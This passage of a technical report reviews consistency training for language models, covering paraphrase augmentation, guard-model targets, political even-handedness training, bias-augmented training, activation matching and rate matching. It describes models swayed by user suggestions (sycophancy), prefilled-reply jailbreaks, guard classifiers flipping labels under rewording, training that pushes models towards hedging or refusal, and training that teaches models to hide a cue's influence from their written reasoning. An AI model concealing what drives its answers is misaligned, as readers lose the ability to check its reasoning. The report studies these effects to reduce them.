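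with $\lambda = 1$. Suppose the two versions in the table ask about a finding that is absent, so the correct answer is "no". Adding 3 to the log-odds of "yes" lowers the consistency loss by 0.31 but raises the accuracy term from 2.1 to 7.1, so the shortcut no longer pays.

The accuracy term is the augmentation loss applied to both versions of the question, with a single correct answer $y$. A moral dilemma may have no correct answer to use as $y$, so the developer has to prevent collapse in some other way.

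### Targets without a correct answer

One substitute is an anchor to the original model, a penalty for moving away from the answers it gave before training:

$$L = L_{\text{con}} + \beta\sum_{v}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(\cdot \mid v)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid v)\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the anchor. If the original answers are 0.8 and 0.4 and training brings both to the same value, the consistency loss is zero, and only the anchor term depends on which value it is.

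| Probability both versions agree on | Anchor penalty (with $\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | Infinite |

The penalty is lowest at 0.6, the average of the two original answers. It rules out false certainty, but it is only 0.04 higher at 0.5, so it does little to stop the model drifting towards indecision. The anchor also makes agreement harder, since both answers have to move to reach it. If $\beta$ is too large, the model stays at 0.8 and 0.4.

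The other substitute is to average the model's answers over a balanced set of versions before training, then use augmentation to train the model to give that average on every version. This gives 0.6 directly and needs no second loss, but errors common to all the versions become part of the target.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) worked on guard models, which check whether a chat assistant's reply is safe. Deciding what is safe involves some judgment, although their accuracy benchmark treats human labels as correct. They had a language model paraphrase each reply, computed one target from the guard's safety scores for the whole set, and trained every score towards it. Their results show how averaging can go wrong.

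They tried three kinds of target, and the guards flipped least in most comparisons when the target was the mean. But the guards' scores also drifted upwards until some models no longer rated any reply as confidently unsafe, which is a milder form of answering "Yes" to everything. Accuracy fell by 0.7% of its starting value for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Averaging alone cannot cause the drift, because replacing each score in a set with the set's mean leaves the average unchanged. The drift probably arose during training, when an adjustment made for one set of replies changed the scores of others.

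The median had similar problems. Their own method, the skew-aware target, looks at the shape of the scores after converting them to log-odds. It measures how lopsided they are from the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$:

$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

The target is the 25th percentile if a few scores lie far above the rest, and the 75th if a few lie far below. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is about the 40th percentile, which biases the target slightly towards "unsafe". Suppose five paraphrases of a reply get safety scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The mean is 0.39 and the median is 0.20, while the skew-aware target is the 25th percentile, 0.15.

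This was the only target that raised accuracy for both the larger and the smaller models, by an average of 2.75% and 2.36% relative to their starting accuracy. But the guards flipped more often on ambiguous replies with this target than with the mean as the target (28.7% against 13.8% for the larger models).

The method's rules for lopsided scores suit value questions because they treat the two labels symmetrically, so renaming the actions would not change the result. Its use of the 40th percentile, however, favours one label, which makes sense when passing a harmful reply is the worse error but would be arbitrary for most dilemmas. The method also makes split answers look more settled, since it turned five scores ranging from 0.10 to 0.90 into a target of 0.15. For value questions, a fixed average over balanced versions is the safer default because the target still reflects the disagreement.

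### Results on new questions and wordings

Sadanandan and Behzadan trained on 500 pairs of paraphrased questions using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. On 158 test questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and the average gap in log-odds between two wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130, which could easily be chance.

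They also tested the model on 250 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays. Flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 is a whole number, so these figures may be averages over several runs. The hospital and patients were new, but the wording changes were the same kind as in training.

For the guard models, Pinneri and Louizos grouped replies by their original safety score (confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe) and measured how often at least one paraphrase reversed a reply's label. After training with the skew-aware target, the average rate across the three groups fell for all six models, for example from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard and from 35.0% to 6.5% for the smaller ShieldGemma. Average accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points. Their abstract gives the gain as about 2.5%, which is relative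 to the starting accuracy.

Another result in the paper shows that the grouped flip rates are unreliable. Temperature scaling makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme without moving any across the 0.5 threshold, so it cannot change any label. Yet it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous replies from 50% to 3%. The drop must come from replies moving between groups. Training can also move replies between groups, so part of the reported gain may come from that movement.

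A second concern is that some of the paraphrases change the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs that the filtering model accepted counted as equivalent, though a stricter confidence threshold raised this figure. One published pair matches "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", although the second allows authorised people in.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and mathematics. Each example requires the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that it would choose the same option for both. The test questions are new, but the same two models wrote the paraphrases for training and testing. Choi measures inconsistency by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings, and reports it as a negative logarithm. The table converts these figures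 back to standard deviations, so lower values mean more consistent accuracy.

| | Spread across wordings, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220, 0.162 | 78.1%, 79.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.158, 0.138 | 69.7%, 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.139, 0.132 | 80.2%, 82.1% |
| **Mathematics** | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.264, 0.201 | 73.8%, 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.151, 0.163 | 34.4%, 40.5% |
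| Qwen3-4B | 0.045, 0.035 | 94.2%, 95.1% |

Llama improved most, but Choi had built the benchmark from questions on which Llama was inconsistent. Almost any change to Llama would make it look more consistent on those questions, so Mistral and Qwen give a fairer estimate of the training's effect. Their gains on knowledge questions are small. On mathematics, Mistral became less consistent and Llama lost 5.3 points of accuracy.

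Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, used GPT-4 to prepare training examples for two weaker Llama models. GPT-4 wrote four paraphrases of each factual question, answered them, and shortened its answers. It then chose the best answer for each paraphrase from a list that included the known correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on these examples, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights, and measured how often one answer to a question implied another.

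They report that the trained models are more than twice as consistent as the originals, but ordinary fine-tuning produced most of that gain. On new questions, full fine-tuning without the matched versions raised Llama 3 8B's consistency score from 0.216 to 0.501, and adding them raised it to 0.531. The corresponding scores for Llama 2 7B were 0.218, 0.388 and 0.421. The matched versions therefore account for 10% to 16% of the improvement.

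Raj and colleagues also trained on paraphrases from one dataset, TruthfulQA, and tested on three others. Training with LoRA hardly generalized, slightly reducing consistency for Llama 2 and slightly increasing it for Llama 3. Full fine-tuning made both models much more consistent.

### Does an explicit loss add anything?

Raj and colleagues used no consistency loss, and Sadanandan and Behzadan did not report a model trained on the accuracy term alone. They mention that giving the accuracy term more weight reduced the gains in consistency, which suggests that the consistency loss contributed to those gains. A more direct test comes from robotics.

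In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues studied OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. Its developers had fine-tuned it on one fixed instruction for each of ten tasks. Li and colleagues trained it further on the same demonstrations with 210 paraphrased instructions. A control model received the same amount of extra training on the original instructions only. The table shows success rates across 250 attempts.

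| Extra training | Original instruction | Paraphrase from the training set | Held-out wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Original instructions only | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Paraphrases and consistency loss | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Augmentation removed nearly all the damage from rewording, and the control rules out extra training as the cause of the improvement. The held-out wordings were more conversational than those in training, with polite phrases and filler words.

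Success was 2.0 points lower on paraphrases and 2.4 points lower on held-out wordings when a symmetric KL loss was added than with augmentation alone. Both 95% intervals include zero and rule out a gain of more than about 3 points. The loss had little difference left to reduce, because training every wording on the same correct movement already brings the model's answers together. Before the extra training, its answers to the original and paraphrased instructions were 6.62 nats apart at each step of an action.

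The finding may not fully carry over to moral questions, which have no recorded correct movement. But once a developer has chosen a target, even an average of the model's own answers, augmentation trains the model towards it on every version. An explicit loss seems most useful when there is no target, which is also when it is most likely to collapse. Li and colleagues' results give a further reason to check the target. Combining the untrained model's responses to three paraphrases would have made a poor target, because the combined responses succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 47.6% for one paraphrase and 85.6% for the original instruction.

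They also checked whether the trained model had become consistent by ignoring its instructions. When they gave it the instruction for a different task, it completed the task in the scene only 2.8% of the time, about as rarely as before training (2.4%), so its behavior still depended on the instruction. A developer working on value judgments could run a similar check with pairs of dilemmas whose answers ought to differ.

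### Results on new kinds of change

Few of these studies tested a type of framing that was missing from training. Li and colleagues left out instructions with typing errors and irregular capitals. These instructions reduced OpenVLA's success by 28.8 points before it was trained on other paraphrases and by 6.8 points afterward. Some of them also changed the wording, so the test does not isolate the effect of typing errors.

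Pinneri and Louizos tested their guards on more distant paraphrases, written in four styles that were not in the training data: Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic and pirate talk. Among replies that the guards had scored as confidently unsafe, the rate of label flips fell for all six models. Among confidently safe replies, it rose for three of the six, from 18.9% to 26.9% in the worst case. The guards still changed their label on 56% to 82% of ambiguous replies.

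Raj and colleagues wrote adversarial versions of their factual questions. Llama 3 8B's consistency on these was 0.375 before training, and 0.371 or 0.367 after LoRA training on their examples, depending on the dataset.

These results provide little evidence about value judgments. Developers who train a model on paraphrases have no good reason yet to expect its judgments to stay consistent when the point of view, option order or polarity of the question changes.

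### Political Consistency Training

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to training on value judgments in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, though they work with written arguments instead of choices between options. They study what they call covert political bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats the two sides differently. In their example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point attack on Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticism of particular laws and movements.

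Their benchmark pairs 50 sets of subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model receives the same request about both subjects, once in favour and once against. Judge models then produce two scores:

- **Sentiment Consistency** compares the two replies for one-sided rhetoric, such as extra caveats for one side, using a list of 38 techniques.
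- **Helpfulness Consistency** rates how directly each reply does what the user asked.

The researchers use both measures because each is easy to do well on alone. A model can be balanced by hedging on everything, which makes it useless, or helpful by arguing for whatever the prompt favours, which makes it slanted. The helpfulness score has a misleading name, because it averages the ratings of single replies and never compares the two sides. A model that helped one side fully and refused the other would score 50%, the same as one that gave both sides half an answer.

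Training uses about 500 prompts for each aim. The model, Qwen3-14B, writes replies, a judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. On helpfulness prompts, the reward rises with the helpfulness score. On sentiment prompts, the judge compares the reply with two anchor texts that Gemini wrote in advance, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and places it on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3, midway between the anchors, earns the most. The reward is

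$$r = r_{\text{bias}}(b) \times r_{\text{aux}}(h)$$

where $b$ is the position on that scale and $h$ is a separate rating of helpfulness.

Because the scores for balance and helpfulness are multiplied, a reply gets no credit for doing well on one if it scores 0 on the other. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a balanced but useless reply gets 1 and 0, and a helpful but one-sided reply gets 0 and 1. Adding the scores would give each reply 1 out of a possible 2, while multiplying them gives each 0.

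Phan and colleagues evaluated the result with a different judge, GPT-5.5, and on Anthropic's public Even-handedness benchmark. The benchmark's paired requests use quite different templates, and it checks whether a model helps both sides or declines both.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
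| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model beat every larger model on both of the paper's own scores, including the next best, Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The Even-handedness result is more convincing, because those scores rely on much the same list of techniques and idea of helpfulness that the training rewarded. The trained model still showed a lot of slant on the sentiment score. If the three grades count as 0, 50 and 100, its average of 61.5% means that the judge marked some bias in at least 38.5% of pairs.

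Two other tests differ more from the training task. One asks the model to trade off the lives of people from different groups and infers how much it values each. Training reduced the distance from equal value in all four categories of people. On a logarithmic scale where 0 means equal value, the distances ranged from 0.42 to 1.58 before training and from 0.29 to 1.18 after. Training on political essays apparently changed answers to a very different kind of question, although large inequalities remained. The other test places the model's policy choices on a map of US politicians. Phan and colleagues report somewhat more centrist preferences, but note that the midpoint between two parties is not necessarily the consensus view.

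Prompting alone did not have the same effect. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's public instruction to be even-handed, Sentiment Consistency rose, but Helpfulness Consistency fell by about as much.

The method's main weakness is that it defines balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning anchor. If the left-leaning anchor is more extreme, the midpoint leans left, and the model learns to treat that lean as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked their anchors for this problem, but a language model wrote all of them, and nobody has tested human-written ones. The subjects are also mostly American, and the training covers only single replies, though slant can build up over a conversation.

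The paired prompts are also not versions of one question in the sense used elsewhere in this report. Obama and Reagan did different things, and a fair critic could have more to say against one of them. Rewarding similar treatment assumes that both sides deserve it, which is itself a political judgment. The researchers did not measure whether the trained model gives the same answer when someone rewords a question. Their results are good evidence that about 1,000 prompts can make a model treat opposing sides more alike, but weaker evidence that the model's own judgments will stay the same when the framing changes.

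Phan and colleagues suggest the same design for sycophancy, with one anchor from a model told to flatter the user and another from a model told to contradict them.

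## Training a model to ignore leading cues

A developer can delete a leading remark from a prompt and use the model's answer to the remaining question as the training target. Suppose a model favours refusing when someone asks plainly, but favours assisting when the same person adds "I'm inclined to say B", where B is assisting. Refusing can then be the target for both prompts, and nobody has to write a correct answer or find a compromise between the two. This differs from reordering the options, where neither order has a better claim to be the target and a symmetric consistency loss treats them alike.

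Training a model to ignore added text makes sense only if the text is a cue, meaning that it hints at an answer without giving a reason that should count. The model's answer without the cue must also be good enough to copy. Both conditions are easier to meet on exam-style questions, which the experiments used, than on moral ones.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced this kind of training and called it BCT. It has three steps:

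1. Ask the model a question without any cue and keep its reply, including the reasoning it writes before answering.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the reply from step 1 to the question with the cue.

Because the suggested option is random, the cue is sometimes right. If it always pointed to a wrong option, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and the suggestion would still change its answers.

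How the developer picks the reply in step 1 matters a lot for questions without a correct answer. If the reply $y$ is a random draw from the original model $p_0$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[-\ln p(y\mid v_{\text{cue}})\right] = H(p_0) + \mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(\cdot\mid v_{\text{plain}})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid v_{\text{cue}})\right)$$

where $H(p_0)$ is the entropy of the plain replies, which training cannot change. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's replies to the cued question follow the same distribution as its original replies to the plain one. Always keeping the most likely reply would instead push the model towards certainty, as training on a single accepted answer does. Chua and colleagues drew their replies at a temperature of 1, which preserves the distribution on average, though a model that sees only one draw per question might simply memorise it.

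They applied BCT to GPT-3.5 Turbo with one kind of cue, a user's suggested answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, and the researchers varied its place in the prompt. The training data contained 10,000 cued prompts, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the model would not forget how to follow them. As a self-training control, they trained another copy of the model on its own replies to questions without cues, to measure the effect of further training alone.

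The test covered the trained cue and eight other biases, mostly on four sets of questions that played no part in training. The researchers always pointed the cue towards a wrong option $b$ and, for most biases, measured

$$\text{BRR} = P(b \mid \text{cue towards } b) - P(b \mid \text{no cue})$$

which they call the biased reasoning rate. The table gives the rates in percent. The ratio is the rate after BCT divided by the original rate.

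| Bias | What the prompt does | Original | Control | BCT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user suggests an option | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Wrong example | An example carries a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Are you sure? | The user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Black squares | A symbol that marked correct options in the examples now marks a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
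| Irrelevant fact | Trivia draws attention to one option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Hindsight | Earlier bets turned out as expected and the last one did not | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Planted answer | The model's own earlier turn contains a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument | The user passes on reasoning for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Option order | Two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
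| Average of the eight untrained biases | | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

BCT reduced biased reasoning by 86% on the trained cue and by an average of 37% on the other cues. Part of that came from extra training of any kind, so the reductions compared with the control are about 81% and 29%.

Much of the transfer comes from training on 64 paraphrases of the suggestion. When Chua and colleagues trained on a single wording, the average ratio on the untrained biases was 0.80, a 20% reduction, compared with 37% with the paraphrases. Varying the wording of a cue takes little effort, and a developer working on moral questions could copy the method directly.

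Some of the biased replies were hard to spot because their reasoning was coherent. The researchers read 971 replies to exam questions and found coherent reasoning for the answer the cue suggested in 27.2% of the original model's replies, compared with 15.1% after BCT. A fluent rationalisation of a moral verdict is harder to catch, because there is no answer key to check it against.

Training against cues did not make the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues wrote ten rewordings of each of several hundred questions and measured the entropy of the model's answers across them. The entropy was 1.01 bits for the original model, about the same as an even split between two answers, and 1.10 bits for both the BCT model and the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower score was possible. A developer who trains a model to resist suggestions should therefore expect its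 answers to keep changing when a question is reworded.

### Option order has no plain version

When two options swapped places, the model changed its choice 51% of the time before BCT and 49% after, and the control did just as well. Chua and colleagues suggest that their method barely reduces this bias because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. The options must appear in some order, so this cue can't be deleted from the prompt.

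The measurement is also weak because the researchers assumed that an unbiased model would never change its choice of which of two chatbot replies was better. A model choosing at random would change its choice about 50% of the time, so GPT-3.5 may barely have been able to tell the replies apart. Training on cues would not fix that either. Still, the failure matters here because judging which reply is better is closer to a value judgment than anything else in the test suite.

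If a developer treated one order as the plain version, BCT would build the position bias into the model. Take the invented model from the discussion of averaging, which chose action 1 with probability 0.80 when it came first and 0.35 when it came second. If the first order were the reference, training would pull both probabilities to 0.80. The model would then be perfectly consistent, but it would choose action 1 much more often than its balanced average of 0.58.

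The balanced average is a better target for both orders. Another possibility is to ask an open question that lists no options, whose answer could serve as the plain reply because no option order can affect it. Huang used this format when he let models write their decisions in their own words. No published experiment has trained on such targets, and the story may still mention one course of action before the other.

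### Matching internal states

BCT compares what the model writes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared what it computes on the way. Their activation consistency training, or ACT, pushes the hidden states for the cued prompt towards those that the original model produced for the plain one:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{t,l}(v_{\text{cue}}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(v_{\text{plain}})\right\|^2\right]$$

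Here $h_{t,l}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, and $h^0$ is the same quantity in the original model, which stays fixed.

Before training, the researchers checked whether matching hidden states would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B exam questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its hidden states with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the change. Overwriting a single layer gave 65%, which is why ACT covers all layers.

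During training, Irpan and colleagues matched only the text that both prompts share at the end, because matching every token made the model behave erratically. If the user says "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before asking the question, the loss covers the whole question. If the remark comes last, almost no text follows it, so the loss compares very little.

After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggestion 64.0% of the time. If the conditions were the same as in the overwriting test, training achieved about 40% of the gain from overwriting. Across five models, up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally well. Models trained with ACT tended to resist suggestions slightly more, and those trained with BCT tended to have slightly higher exam accuracy.

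In the same paper, Irpan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues. This did worse than BCT in every comparison except for a tie on sycophancy in the smallest model. Training targets borrowed from an older model bring in its mistakes on exam questions, and would bring in its opinions on moral questions.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) moves the comparison to other parts of the network. Each layer of these models has an attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which then transforms each token separately. The paper's AttCT method matches how much each token draws on the others in the attention step, using Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the difference. Its MLPCT method matches the values inside the MLP, using cosine distance.

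On held-out tests, AttCT reduced biased reasoning to a ratio of 0.019 and MLPCT to 0.19, averaged over five models, both substantially better than BCT. On a separate test built on exam questions, ACT had the best ratio, 0.03. These figures may be weak evidence of how the methods handle unseen cues, since "held-out" can mean new questions with a familiar cue.

ACT, MLPCT and AttCT also changed Gemma-3-4B's hidden states in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the middle layers, while BCT's change was nearly unrelated to theirs. The choice between BCT and this group therefore probably matters more than the choice within it.

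That choice depends on where the pressure appears in the conversation. When an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, the prompt before them is the same with and without the attack. Gautam and colleagues explain that methods that match internal states therefore have nothing to compare, and only BCT worked. In conversations where the user kept rejecting the model's replies, BCT removed nearly all expressions of frustration, while the other three methods made them slightly worse. A user disputing a moral verdict over several turns is closer to that case than to a single remark at the top of an exam question, although the test measured distress rather than changes of opinion.

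### Rate matching

BCT trains the model to reproduce the whole reply to a prompt without the cue. That reply never mentions the cue, so the training also teaches the model not to mention it. A model could learn not to write "you suggested B" while still being swayed by the suggestion. Its reasoning would then be less useful to anyone reading it to find out what influenced its answer.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, avoid this by training only on how often an answer occurs. They sample $N$ replies to the question with the cue and $N$ without it. For each reply, $T$ is 1 if it gives the option that the cue points to and 0 otherwise. If $p_x$ is the share of cued replies that give this option and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the share of plain replies that do, each cued reply earns the reward

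$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x)$$

Suppose the model gives the suggested option in 40% of cued replies and 5% of plain ones. The gap is 0.35, so a reply that follows the cue gets a reward of $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$ and one that does not gets $0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.14$. Reinforcement learning then makes the suggested option less common. When the cued rate has fallen to 10%, the rewards are $-0.045$ and $0.005$, and at 5% they are zero. If the cued rate falls below the plain rate, the gap turns negative and the rewards push the cued rate back up.

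The formula comes from asking for the smallest possible squared gap, $\tfrac{1}{2}(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})^2$. For a model that gives reply $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, the gradient of the rate is

$$\nabla p_x = \mathbb{E}_y\left[(T - p_x)\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x)\right]$$

so reducing the squared gap amounts to rewarding each reply by $-(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x)$. Estimating $p_x$ from a sample adds an error of order $1/N$, which is small at the 128 replies the researchers used. Nothing in the reward depends on how the reply explains itself.

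Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, a model that reasons before it answers. They trained on one cue, an argument for a wrong option that the user had read somewhere. They tested on expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the trained cue and five others: a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, a planted answer, wrong examples and the black squares.

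| | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Following the trained cue | Fell more, in both models | Fell, in both models |
| Following the five unseen cues, Llama | Fell | Fell equally |
| Following the five unseen cues, GPT OSS | No significant change | Fell |
| Mentioning the unseen cues when swayed | Fell substantially in both models | No significant fall on any cue |
| Mentioning the trained cue when swayed | Fell substantially in both models | Fell in GPT OSS only |

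BCT failed on GPT OSS mostly because of the planted answer, which the model followed significantly more often after training. The planted answer was the only cue that appeared in an earlier turn of the conversation.

The researchers counted mentions of the cue only in replies to questions where the answer switched to the suggested option when the cue was added. Because they sampled one reply with the cue and one without, some of these switches could have happened by chance. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 30 answers switch towards the cue before training, 21 because of the cue and 9 by chance. If the model mentions the cue in 60% of the switches it caused and 10% of the chance switches, the overall rate is 45%. If training cuts the switches caused by the cue to 6 and the chance switches stay at 9, the overall rate falls to 30%, even though the model is just as likely to mention the cue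 when it causes a switch.

The drop in switches cannot fully explain the loss of mentions, since rate matching cut the switches on Llama's unseen cues by the same amount without a significant fall in mentions. A control version of BCT trained only on plain prompts also kept mentions near their original level. The loss therefore comes from making the model copy replies that ignore the cue, although the measurements may overstate the loss. The researchers also counted any oblique reference to the cue as a mention, which is a lenient standard for all the models.

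In the original BCT experiments, the model rarely acknowledged biases even before training, so training could do little to reduce this. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 replies that followed a bias and found that the original GPT-3.5 acknowledged the suggested answer in 4% of cases and the argument in 4%. It never acknowledged most of the other biases.

Rate matching sampled 128 replies to each of two versions of 64 questions, or 16,384 replies, while BCT trained on 4,096 examples, so rate matching took about four times the compute. But it needed far fewer questions, since BCT had no significant effect with fewer than about 2,000. Rate matching could therefore suit moral questions well, because good dilemmas are scarce.

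### Four methods on the same data

The published results for these methods are hard to compare because each method was introduced with its own models, data and tests. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching on the same 1,213 questions. They recorded their predictions in advance, and 14 of the 27 they scored were correct.

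All four methods made the models follow the trained cue less often. On Gemma, BCT and rate matching removed at least three quarters of the cue's effect, and ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama, rate matching removed nearly all of it and BCT removed the least. Every method worked less well on five unseen types of cue. Rate matching generalized best to these cues, while BCT left Llama almost unchanged.

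Some of the apparent resistance was an artefact of Gemma's preference for "D". After rate matching, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of questions without any cue, and a model that answers "D" regardless will seem to resist every cue that names another letter. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted for this preference, rate matching did about as well as BCT on Gemma's unseen cues and still clearly outperformed it on Llama. On Gemma, the self-training control achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction on the trained cue, although its training included no cues.

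The cue's position in the prompt made a large difference. All the training cues came before the question. When the researchers moved them to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the cues' effect on both models, and BCT made Llama follow them more than it had before training. Cue strength does not explain this. Among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often in both positions, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

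Placing BCT's training cues at four different points in the prompt fixed the problem for cues at the end on both models, but halved the effect for cues at the start on Llama. Chua and colleagues' original recipe also varied the position. People seeking advice usually tell their story first and add their own opinion at the end, so a developer working on value questions has good reason to vary the position too.

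Gupta and colleagues also tested correct cues. They took questions that the models had answered wrongly and added a hint towards either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint on more than half of these questions. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones. This is consistent with the training objectives, each of which is at its minimum when the model ignores the cue completely.

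Two variants of BCT were meant to teach the model to tell right cues from wrong ones by letting the target depend on whether the cue was correct. One used the answer key to correct the model's reply when the cue was right. The other shifted the target towards the suggested option, as if the user were right with some fixed probability. Both weakened BCT's effect on wrong cues as well as on right ones.

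The study used small models that answered with a single letter, whereas BCT and rate matching were designed for written reasoning. The loss of useful cues still appeared with all four methods, so it probably does not depend on the details of any one of them.

### Changes for value questions

Training a model to ignore leading cues can remove only part of the framing effect on its value judgments. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, changing the point of view changed more than twice as many verdicts as adding a persuasive line. A model that fully resisted leading remarks would still be affected by point of view, and developers have to adapt these training methods in several ways to reduce the effect of persuasive lines.

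The biased reasoning rate counts moves towards a wrong answer, but a dilemma may not have a wrong answer. A developer can instead add a cue towards each action in turn and compare the results. Suppose a model chooses to assist with probability 0.60 when asked plainly, 0.85 when the user leans towards assisting and 0.35 when the user leans towards refusing. The gap of 0.50 between the two cued probabilities measures the cue's influence. If training brings all three probabilities to 0.90, the gap disappears, but the model has also changed its judgment. Reporting the probability without a cue before and after training reveals this change.

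Deleting the leading cue from a dilemma does not make the question neutral, because the model's plain answer also depends on wording and option order. One remedy is to draw the plain answer used as the training target from a randomly chosen wording and order each time, and to choose the wording and order of the cued question independently. On average, the target then weights all wordings and orders equally. If the answers include written reasoning, the developer has to rewrite references to "option A" when the order changes. Rate matching avoids this because it scores only the final choice. Copying plain answers also copies their faults, and Imran and colleagues note that consistency training can make existing faults worse.

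**Refusals.** Rate matching compares how often the model picks the suggested option, and declining to answer lowers that rate as well as any change of mind. If the cued rate is 0.80 and the plain rate is 0.60, a model that declined a quarter of the cued questions would match the rates exactly and earn no penalty. The danger is real, since Phan and colleagues report that training for balanced tone alone pushed their model towards hedging and refusal. Imran and colleagues describe an extension that would close this loophole. It gives each possible outcome $k$ its own rate and adds up the rewards:

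$$r = -\sum_k (p_k - p_{\text{ref},k})(T_k - p_k)$$

If "declines to choose" is one of the outcomes, refusing more often under the cue costs the model reward.

Imran and colleagues also propose pulling every version towards the average rate, which would suit cases such as option order, where no version is the clean one. As written, their reward applies only to versions outside the reference set, so a developer would have to extend it to all of them. The average could also drift during training. They describe an anchor reward that ties reference rates to their original values, but they left it out of their experiments, arguing that drift was unlikely because the cue pointed to a random wrong answer. That argument does not apply to a dilemma with two defensible options. Nobody has yet published a test of the symmetric reward.

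**Cues that carry reasons.** In a chemistry question, "I lean towards B" gives a model no evidence about the answer. In a question about the user's own life, the same words express a preference, and most people would say that someone's wishes count when they are deciding whether to move abroad or leave a job. Arguments are even harder to handle. Chua and colleagues treated an argument for a wrong answer as a distraction, but in a moral discussion an argument should often change the verdict. Developers can apply the earlier rule here and train only on remarks that two independent readers agree give no reason for a different answer.

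Testing also requires questions where the model should change its verdict. In a dilemma about a promise, for example, the added line might reveal that the other person has already released the user from it. The results on correct hints suggest that training could also weaken the model's response to such lines. Comparing how much they change the verdict before and after training would show whether the model still responds to what the user says about the situation.

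## When a model becomes more consistent but not better

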